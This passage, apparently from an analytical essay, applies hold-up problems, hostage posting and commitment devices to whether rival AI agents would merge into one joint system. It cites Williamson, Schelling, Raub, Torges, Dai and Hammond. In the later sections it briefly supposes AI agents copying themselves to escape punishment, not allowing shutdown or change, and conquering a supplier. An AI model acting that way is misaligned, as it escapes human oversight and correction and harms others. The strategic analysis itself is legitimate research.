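Cash works best in this model because the buyer should sometimes cancel, and the forfeited $12 then covers the producer's loss. If the buyer had to destroy the $12 instead, the price would be almost $36 and the buyer would expect to gain about $17, less than with no hostage. For A and B, however, the merger is always worth completing once A has done the training, so B should never lose its hostage and the hostage doesn't need to compensate anyone.

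### Screening and deterrence

Before a deal, an offer of a hostage can help an agent choose a partner, because a partner that plans to break its word expects to lose whatever it posts. After the deal, the hostage can deter a partner that would otherwise break its word.

A hostage used only for screening can be worthless to the party that receives it. Williamson imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because the recipient will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her.

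Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the modern example of an employer deciding whether to pay for the training of a new employee, who might then leave for a better job. An employee who buys a house near the office will find it expensive to leave. The employer may also learn something from the purchase, since an employee who secretly expected an offer from another city would weaken their own bargaining position by buying. In Raub's model, a hostage can be used to identify reliable people only if they give up less by posting it than unreliable people do. Likewise, A could learn something from B's willingness to lock up resources during construction if a B that was secretly courting a third agent would lose more by doing so.

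### How much B must post

In Raub's simplest model, a hostage works if the giver values it more than the gain from breach. In the running example, A has spent 20 units on training, and the original terms give B 50 of the 120 units of output. If they renegotiate and split the surplus equally, B gets 60, so B must value the hostage at more than 10. If B can make a final offer, it can get 80, so it must value the hostage at more than 30. If A's investment also shifts the outside options to 30 for A and 50 for B, an equal split of the surplus above those options gives B 70, so B must value the hostage at more than 20.

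B may refuse to post that much. If B can make a final offer, it would get 50 from a merger without the training, the same as under the original terms. It would therefore want better terms before posting anything.

Accidents also limit how large a hostage B will post. Suppose the agents bargain to an equal split and a hardware fault might destroy the hostage even if B keeps its word. A's training is worth 5 units to B, the difference between 50 and 45. If the chance of a fault is one in five, B will post at most 25. If it is one in two, B will post at most 10, which is too little to deter it from reopening the terms. Raub's extended model has an upper limit of this kind whenever the giver can lose the hostage without misbehaving.

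A hostage makes B keep to the contract, but the contract must still give A a reason to train the system. A contract that gives B 50 units and A the rest provides that reason, while a fixed share of seven-twelfths does not. That contract needed a court to enforce it, but a large enough hostage could replace the court.

### Bargaining over the hostage's return

All these calculations assume that B loses the hostage for good as soon as it breaks the agreement. Suppose instead that A holds the hostage, has no use for it, and can give it back at any time.

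B posts a hostage worth 12 units and then refuses to merge on the original terms. If the talks fail, B keeps its 40 units of output but loses the hostage, so its outside option is effectively 28. The agents can avoid that loss by agreeing on new terms that include the hostage's return. Splitting the surplus equally gives A 66 and B 54. B gains 4 by reopening the terms, so the hostage was too small. It has to be worth more than 20, twice the earlier minimum.

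If B can make a final offer, no hostage of this kind is large enough. B offers A slightly more than 40 units in exchange for a new deal and the hostage. A accepts, because the alternative is 40 units and an object it does not want.

Schelling noticed the same weakness in penalties owed to an outsider. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten, if refused, to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests making bets with so many people that the seller cannot afford to negotiate with them all, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

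A and B could build a device that destroys the hostage unless they merge on the original terms. The device would also have to detect side payments. Otherwise, B could demand that A secretly pay it 10 units, then complete the merger as written without losing its hostage. The agents would in effect be bargaining over the hostage's return again.

### Why a valuable hostage invites seizure

If A could use the hostage, B would find it harder to buy back cheaply, but A would have a reason to keep it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman considers a buyer who orders rice for delivery next month. A deposit discourages the buyer from refusing the rice, but it tempts the seller to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead sends his eldest son to stay with the seller, the buyer has just as much to lose, and the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy.

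The same temptation arises if B deposits 12 units of spare compute with A. A could provoke a dispute, blame B, keep the deposit and then split the 120 units equally. It would finish with 72 units instead of 70. Changing the size of the deposit would not solve this, because A gains whatever B loses. Any deposit large enough to deter B from breaking the agreement is also large enough to tempt A to stage a breach.

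A hostage that A has no use for removes this temptation only if A cannot sell it back to B. Suppose A stages a breach and the new deal includes the hostage's return. An equal split then gives A 60 units plus half of what the hostage is worth to B. If the hostage is worth more than 20 to B, as it must be to deter B, A gets more than the 70 it was promised.

Williamson gives several reasons why cash may be a poor hostage in business. The producer may contrive a cancellation or exploit a technicality. It may claim to have invested more than it did, which the buyer may find hard to check. It may also use gaps in the contract to haggle. The danger is greatest when the producer could use its specialised assets to enter the buyer's own market. A would be a similarly risky choice to hold B's deposit if it controlled a half-built joint system and could run it alone.

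| What happens to the hostage | Value to A | Needed against an equal split | Needed against a final offer | Does A gain by staging a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device destroys it if B reopens the terms | None | More than 10 | More than 30 | No |
| A can return it as part of a new deal | None | More than 20 | No amount is enough | Yes, if it is large enough to deter B |
| A can keep it or return it | The same as to B | More than 10 | More than 30 | Yes, if it is large enough to deter B |

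People may still prefer a hostage that compensates them. Raub reports that such compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation in laboratory experiments.

### What an AI agent could post

Agents with different goals should find it easier than companies do to think of a hostage that only one of them wants. If B's goal is to make staples, a warehouse of finished staples could be worth 12 units to B but little more than its scrap value to A. Exclusive access to a site that suits only staple-making could also serve as a hostage.

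Digital assets are less suitable as hostages because they can be copied. If B handed over an archive that it values highly but kept a copy, it would lose nothing when A deleted the archive. Friedman gives a medieval example of a similar problem. John Marshal, who held an English castle against King Stephen, promised to surrender it unless help arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. An AI agent could replace a copied file much more easily, so A would need proof that no other copy existed.

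Stephen had also overestimated what William was worth to his father. A would face the same risk with the staples, because B could exaggerate how much it cared about them. To check, A would have to understand B's goals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of how advanced AI systems might make binding commitments, warns that systems trained by today's methods might remain as opaque to one another as human brains are.

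Chips and energy avoid both problems because B cannot copy them and A can estimate their value from what they could produce. But A can also use them, so it has a reason to seize them unless a device destroys them. Holders will often want to keep assets whose value is easy to prove.

B's own merger-specific investments may be the most practical hostage, because B keeps them and A has nothing to seize. Williamson describes franchise companies that require shopkeepers to rent their land on short leases. A shopkeeper who lets standards slip can lose the site and any money spent on it that he can't recover. Similarly, B could invest in work that only the joint system can use, such as verifying the compromise. General training would be a weaker hostage, since B might secretly keep a copy of the trained system and recover most of its value if the merger failed. A log of B's spending would show how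 much B invested but not how much of it B could salvage.

Investments of this type are also limited because B loses their value if the merger fails, but not if A gives in and the merger goes ahead on new terms. They make B's threat to walk away less believable, but they don't punish B for making it.

### Carrying out the forfeiture

Stephen never killed William, whom he had come to like. By then the castle's owner had already broken his promise, and killing the boy would have gained Stephen nothing. Schelling argues more generally that once a threat has failed, both sides would rather find a way out than see it carried out.

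A would have an even stronger reason not to enforce the forfeiture if doing so also hurt A. Suppose B's hostage is the only copy of a dataset that the merged system needs. If B broke the agreement and A enforced the forfeiture, the system would produce less for both agents' goals, so B could expect A not to enforce it.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests handing the decision to carry out a threat to someone known to be willing to do it. Two people who distrust each other can also leave the stakes with a third person they both trust. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes that AI systems of similar ability could build an arbitrator together, since none could then easily bias it in secret. It also considers automatic devices simple enough for outsiders to inspect, but notes that weather anomalies have nearly triggered nuclear launches by mistake.

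A device that holds a hostage would have a much simpler task than the joint system. It would need to check whether both agents had transferred their resources on the recorded terms by the deadline, and destroy the hostage if B was responsible for a failure. Assigning responsibility would be the difficult part, because A might sabotage the transfer. But if two agents could not build even this device together, they probably could not build the joint system securely, as a merger requires.

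### When both sides are exposed

Companies can also protect a deal by depending on each other. In Williamson's example, two firms have both invested in specialised plant and supply each other. Suppose each sells the other a product for $2 that costs $1 to make, and both agree that if either stops buying, all trade ends. One month the product is worth only $1.90 to each buyer. A firm would lose 10 cents by buying, so it would normally cancel. But cancelling would lose it the $1 it earns on its own sale, so it keeps buying.

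Writing *v* for the product's value to the buyer, *p* for the price and *c* for the cost of making it, each firm's gain from continuing is

(*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c*.

The price cancels out, and each firm stops only when the product is worth less than it costs to make. Neither has handed anything over, and each keeps its own plant if the deal ends. This works only if the firms are similarly exposed. A firm using general-purpose machinery with higher running costs would want to stop trading sooner than the other.

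Williamson applies the hostage idea to Canadian oil companies. Imperial supplied Shell with petroleum products in the Maritime provinces and received products in Montreal in return. Such agreements could lead each company to build a larger refinery than it needed for its own customers, leaving both with spare capacity if the exchange collapsed. When Imperial renewed the agreement in 1972, it added a price penalty if Shell grew faster than normal. A Canadian government study described such terms as a way to restrict competition. Williamson suggests that they may also have kept the two companies equally dependent, because a fast-growing Shell might have built its own refinery and ended the exchange. Both explanations fit the companies' documents, and Williamson accepts that both could be true.

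*Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) compares a standoff between two nuclear powers to an exchange of hostages. Schelling argues that weapons that can hurt the enemy's population but cannot destroy its missiles are stabilising, because they deter an attack without giving either side an advantage in striking first. The threatened population is the military equivalent of a hostage that is worthless to its holder.

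Mutual exposure helps A and B in the same way. Once both have paid for their training, neither gains by renegotiating an equal split. Hostages from both could protect whichever agent pays first until the other has paid too.

But either agent can underinvest without asking for new terms, and so without forfeiting its hostage. Even if the equal split is binding, each gains 5 units by skipping its own training, so they are back in the earlier prisoner's dilemma and net 45 instead of 55.

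Schelling's remedy for mutual distrust is to divide a large commitment into small ones. A and B could each train the system in ten steps that cost 2 units and add 3, and continue only while the other keeps up. Neither would risk more than one step at a time. But the agent that moves second gains half a unit by skipping the last step, since there is no later cooperation to lose, and agents that reason backwards from that point may never begin.

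The agents could instead agree to forfeit their hostages if they fail to train the system. If a device could verify the training perfectly, each hostage would need to be worth more than 5 units. With the imperfect test described earlier, which a trained system passes 90% of the time and an untrained one 40% of the time, each would need to be worth more than 10 units. At 12 units, both agents would do the training. Each would lose an average of 1.2 units to false alarms and net 53.8.

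## Whether hold-up gives rival agents a reason to stay separate

An agent that trusts none of these remedies can still protect itself by refusing to merge. It has good reason to refuse if five claims are true:

1. The merger needs large investments that are worth little outside it.
2. The agents can't make all of these investments and secure the terms at the same moment.
3. Either agent can reopen the terms once the other has invested.
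4. No contract, form of control or hostage is strong enough to prevent this.
5. The investor expects to lose more from hold-up than it gains from merging.

Together, these claims imply that two agents may stay separate even though both would be better off merged. Nobody can yet measure the costs, so the argument rests on theory and on comparisons with firms and states.

### What each claim depends on

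Little of the investment would be merger-specific if most of the work were general training, if agents could quickly convert their data and software for a new partner, or if they started from the same base model. Large merger-specific investments are more likely when different developers built the agents in different ways.

The agents could also reduce A's exposure to hold-up by changing the order of events. They could train the system in small alternating steps, pay each bill jointly as it falls due, or hand their resources to a simple system that does the expensive training later. A would then be exposed only on work that the agents can't divide, verify or postpone, such as explaining a secret training method.

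B can't reopen the terms if its code rules this out and A has verified the code. B might also keep to the terms out of honesty. The October 2026 experiment gives little reason to expect that from current language models, since buyers offered almost nothing to sellers that had already invested.

The claim that no remedy works is the hardest to defend, because a single working remedy would refute it. Either an option with a deadline that can't be extended or a hostage that a device destroys if B breaks its word would be enough. Both need a mechanism that the agents trust before the joint system is finished. But agents that can't build such a mechanism probably can't build a trustworthy joint system either, so they would stay separate whether or not they feared hold-up.

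Hold-up therefore determines whether agents stay separate only when they have intermediate abilities, so that they can verify a finished system but can't protect the investments that lead up to it. Agents could plausibly be in this position, because both can inspect the finished program, but it is harder to prove that B has deleted A's secrets or that A's training was any good.

### How large the gain has to be

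In the running example, the last of the five claims is false. A declines to train the system, but both agents still do better by merging than by staying separate. Hold-up can keep them separate only if it discourages an investment that the merger requires.

Suppose A's 20 units pay for verification, and neither agent will hand over anything until verification is done. The agents could produce a total of 80 units separately, so the merger is worthwhile if it produces more than 100. If they split the surplus equally after A has paid, A receives half of the output. After subtracting the 20 units it spent, A gets more than the 40 it could produce alone only if the output is above 120. Between 100 and 120, hold-up prevents a merger that could have benefited both agents. Above 120, A pays for verification even though it expects B to reopen the terms.

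More generally, write *G* for the amount by which merging raises total output and *c* for the cost of the indispensable investment. The merger is worthwhile if *G* > *c*, but with an equal split the investor goes ahead only if ½*G* > *c*. Hold-up keeps the agents apart when

*c* < *G* < 2*c*,

or in other words when the investment would use up more than half of the gain. If A's spending also shifts the outside options to 30 and 50, the range in which a worthwhile merger fails widens from 100–120 to 100–140. If B can make a final offer, no gain is large enough.

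A might also think B will probably keep its word. At an output of 110, A nets 45 under the original terms and 35 after an equal split. It should invest if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to honour the agreement.

These ranges suggest that hold-up matters least to agents that would otherwise fight. If the alternative to merging is a destructive war, *G* could be many times larger than *c*, and the agents would have good reason to merge even on terms one of them disliked. If they would otherwise coexist peacefully, the gain is smaller and hold-up could easily outweigh it.

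### Cheap coordination, or law and trade

Dai wrote *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* partly in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai argued that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves.

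In the discussion that followed, Dai blamed most failures of human cooperation on enforcement rather than bargaining. Large companies suffer from shirking and infighting, for example, because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. A merged system with a single goal would avoid these problems. But hold-up arises before that system exists, so Dai may be too optimistic about whether the agents would build it, even if he is right about how well it would run.

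Dai also argued more broadly that AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution could, and that competition should favour those that coordinate well. An agent known never to reopen its agreements would certainly attract partners. But this pressure works better on agents that trade repeatedly than on agents that merge once and shut down, unless partners can judge an agent by the conduct of others with the same design. One reply to Dai suggested that AIs might even be worse than people at keeping agreements, because a program that can copy itself anywhere may escape punishment more easily than a person, whose body makes it hard to hide from the authorities.

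Dai's post also identifies an obstacle unrelated to hold-up. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that does so on different terms. If this ruled out many mergers, each agent would have fewer alternative partners, and its investment in any one merger would be more specific to that merger.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs will merge in the way Dai describes, at least for a long time. Barnett expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to vary from one AI to another. AIs may coordinate only modestly better than people do when people hand over control of the world. Barnett also expects laws, compromise and trade to persist, since they emerge fairly reliably among agents with different values and unequal power. Working within a legal system usually takes fewer resources than war, even for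 a powerful agent.

Dai objected that engineers could already "merge" two models by training a new one on their combined data, computing power and methods. Barnett answered that this doesn't reliably produce a single agent that pursues both sets of values.

Hold-up could strengthen Barnett's case, though the case doesn't depend on it. Agents whose abilities are only a little better than ours might be able to check a finished system long before they could protect the work that goes into it. If those abilities keep improving, though, hold-up would delay mergers rather than prevent them.

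### One joint system or several compatible ones

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021), written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, applies transaction-cost economics to a similar choice faced by AI developers who want to stop their systems from fighting one another. The developers could agree on compatible features, such as similar training environments, or build one system together.

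Torges compares compatibility agreements with joint projects on the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and governing and enforcing the agreement. Search costs should be small for both because there are few relevant developers and they probably know one another. Bargaining could be difficult for both. They differ in governance costs. A compatibility agreement largely enforces itself, since a developer that abandons it also harms its own interests, whereas a joint project needs managers and procedures to make two separate teams work together.

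This weakly favours separate systems. Torges knows of no case of parties merging just to solve a coordination problem, although some have pooled resources for other reasons. For instance, European countries founded the physics laboratory CERN together because none could afford its facilities alone. Torges also says that the stakes after deployment could easily outweigh the costs of reaching an agreement, and that an agreement to build a joint system seems "significantly harder to renege on".

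None of the three cost categories is specifically about specific investment. Torges models a problem in which both developers lose if either deviates, so neither has much reason to act opportunistically. Hold-up is different because B gains by reopening the terms. Hold-up could also affect compatible systems if one developer rebuilt its training around a shared standard and the other then demanded concessions over the next version.

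Torges's reasons for leaning towards separate systems also depend on the costs of running a joint team of people. Two AI agents that built a system with a single goal would avoid many of these costs, so by Torges's reasoning they would have less reason to stay separate. However, a joint system is harder to renege on only after it has been built. Torges also mentions that mergers spread technology between the partners, and that preventing this is costly or even impossible. An agent that feared the merger might fail would count this spread of technology as part of its exposure.

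### Better commitments, for good or ill

Whether hold-up gives advanced rival agents a reason to stay separate depends largely on what they could promise each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one much worse off. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through.

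Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to have some advantages here. An agent could carry out instructions that depend on complicated conditions, which might help fill the gaps in an incomplete contract. It could also commit to erasing private information, which people can't do reliably because they can't forget at will. If B could prove that it would erase A's data after a failed merger, A would have much less to fear from revealing it. Hammond and colleagues also mention cryptographic signatures that can prove a model's training took place. Such a signature could help A claim payment for its training, though B would still have to judge whether the training was useful.

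In theory, agents that can read each other's code can reach better agreements, but Hammond and colleagues say that this approach "has yet to find practical applications". They also warn of extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high. The stakes would be very high for an agent deciding whether to hand over everything it owns.

The ability to make commitments also makes threats more credible. If B waits until A has invested and then binds itself to reject any deal that gives A more than slightly over 40, the effect is the same as a final offer. Commitment protects A if B has to make it before A invests and can't replace it later, but it makes hold-up worse if B can choose its commitments after A has invested. A could try to bind itself too, but the merger would fail if the two commitments were incompatible.

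Rigid commitments can also be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They recommend research on agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. Such an agent would cope better with an unforeseen fault during construction, but its partner would have to worry about what it would treat as a reason to renegotiate.

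### Hold-up in continuing trade

So far, the alternative to merging has been for each agent to work alone. Suppose instead that A and B could trade and end up with 48 units each, or 96 in total. A merger with A's training would leave them 100 units after costs, 4 more than trade. But A would not invest in the training if it expected an equal split afterwards, and without the training the merger would produce only 90, so the agents would stay separate and trade.

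This conclusion assumes that trade is safe from hold-up, but traders make specific investments too. A workshop that buys tooling for a single car maker can be held up even if the two never plan to merge. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, argues that governments also pass up productive investments because these would let other governments extract political concessions from them. Consistent with this, Carnegie found that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which helps to enforce trade agreements, increased trade most between politically dissimilar states and also increased investment in fixed capital.

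Hold-up therefore gives the agents a reason to stay separate only if they are more exposed to it while preparing to merge than they would be if they kept trading.

Merging takes less time than a long trading relationship, so it leaves less time for unforeseen events to cause hold-up. Suppose that each month there is a 1% chance of an event that the contract doesn't cover and that lets B reopen the terms. The chance of at least one such event is about 6% over six months of construction and about 70% over ten years of trade. However, this comparison understates the risk of merging, because B's best opportunity to reopen the terms comes at a predictable moment, just before the transfer, and doesn't depend on an unforeseen event.

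Trade usually puts less at risk at any one time. Suppose A spends 2 units a year on adapting its work to B's needs, which adds 3 units of output. Over ten years, A spends 20 units and adds 30, the same as with the training. The agents agree that A will receive 2.5 of the 3 units each year and B 0.5, so each gains 0.5 after subtracting what A spends. If B reopens the terms after A has invested, an equal split gives B 1.5, which is 1 more than agreed. But if A then stops investing, B loses 0.5 in every later year. B does at least as well by keeping its word if it expects at least two more years of trade on average, which is the case if there is always at least a two-in-three chance that trade will continue for another year.

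B has no comparable reason for restraint at the last stage of a merger. But some trade also needs a large investment at the start. If A had to spend 20 units on a data centre beside B's power station, it would be as exposed as it is in the merger, and would stay exposed for as long as it needed the power.

A failed trade is generally easier to recover from than a failed merger. If trade fails, A loses a year's work adapting to B and looks for another customer. By the time a merger fails, A may have revealed its methods, rebuilt itself around B's formats or deleted its saved copies. But a completed merger permanently ends A's exposure to hold-up, which continues for as long as the two agents trade.

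| | On the way to a merger | In continuing trade |
|---|---|---|
| How long is an agent exposed? | From the first specific investment until both transfers are complete | For as long as it has specific assets in the relationship |
| How much is at risk? | The whole investment, and possibly everything the agent owns if it transfers first | Often one round's investment, but much more if trade needs large, durable assets |
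| What can it recover after a failure? | Perhaps little, especially if it has revealed secrets or redesigned itself | Usually most of its other assets and its ability to find new partners |
| What restrains the counterpart? | Safeguards set up in advance | Safeguards and the prospect of future trade |

Trade looks safer than a merger when the agents can divide it into small exchanges and use standard assets, but less safe when it would need large investments that last for decades and the joint system is quick to build.

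An agent that expects its bargaining position to weaken has a reason to merge sooner, but a rival whose position is improving may not agree. Suppose the outside options are 40 each today but will be 30 for A and 50 for B next year. If a merger produces 90 and the agents split the surplus over their outside options equally, A would receive 45 by merging today and 35 by merging next year. A would therefore like to merge at once and fix the terms while their outside options are equal. B would gain 10 by waiting, so it may prefer to trade with A in the meantime.

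### Whether exposure drives states together

States also choose between independence, looser agreements and union, often with no court that has authority over them. In *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, Lake (1996) arranges security relationships on a scale from alliances between independent states to empires, according to who has residual control. As one state's control over the other increases, the expected losses from opportunism fall, but governing takes more resources.

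Lake illustrates this with the early years of the Cold War. The United States formed an alliance with Western European countries because they depended on it and were unlikely to abandon it, and controlling them directly would have been expensive. The Soviet Union had less reason to trust its Eastern European partners and already had troops there, so it built an informal empire.

Applied to AI agents, Lake's trade-off favours merging. A merged system with one goal would be easy to govern, so even a modest risk of opportunism between separate agents might justify building it. But Lake compares relationships that are already in place, and offers much less insight into the risks two agents would take while merging.

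In *Federations*, Rector (2009) comes closer to the agents' choice by asking why states would give up their independence when they could cooperate through an alliance or a customs union. Rector argues that some states expect looser cooperation to expose them to extortion by their partners, so they refuse to cooperate more closely without a federal constitution.

The cases include Australia's colonies, which federated without New Zealand, and later unions in East Africa and the Caribbean, which collapsed. Rector also argues that the leaders of Buenos Aires and Prussia built Argentina and Germany largely through federal agreements rather than conquest. These states already wanted to cooperate closely, so the cases don't show that exposure to hold-up would give otherwise indifferent rivals a reason to unite.

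A stronger state may also respond to the risk of hold-up by taking control. Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, argues that colonial rule was more likely where the profits of foreign investments were especially easy to seize or protect. A powerful AI agent that feared hold-up might likewise try to conquer its supplier instead of negotiating. Historians dispute this account of empire. An abstract on the Legal History Blog (2022) rejects it for French Africa, arguing that investors there had no such problem of credible commitment. It attributes the pattern of investment to material conditions, economic beliefs and French policy.

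Carnegie's findings about the WTO, by contrast, suggest that exposed states can remain independent if an institution penalises breaking agreements. But the protection is incomplete, as a later book chapter, *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (Carnegie, 2015), argues that such institutions also push coercion into other policy areas. A shared enforcer could help AI agents trade safely, but it could also hold them to the terms of a merger, so its existence wouldn't by itself favour either merging or staying separate.

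Specific investment therefore pushed some states together and led others to hold back, depending on what protection they could get and when. Rector's vulnerable states could insist on a constitution before they exposed themselves. For merging agents, the joint system serves as the constitution, but they have to invest in building and verifying it before it can protect them.

The cost of that initial work could decide whether they merge. Suppose A's indispensable investment still costs 20 units, but A has to spend only 4 of them before the transfer, and the merged system spends the other 16. If they bargain to an equal split after A has spent the 4, A nets more than 40 whenever the output is above 104. Hold-up then prevents a worthwhile merger only if the output would be between 100 and 104, instead of between 100 and 120.
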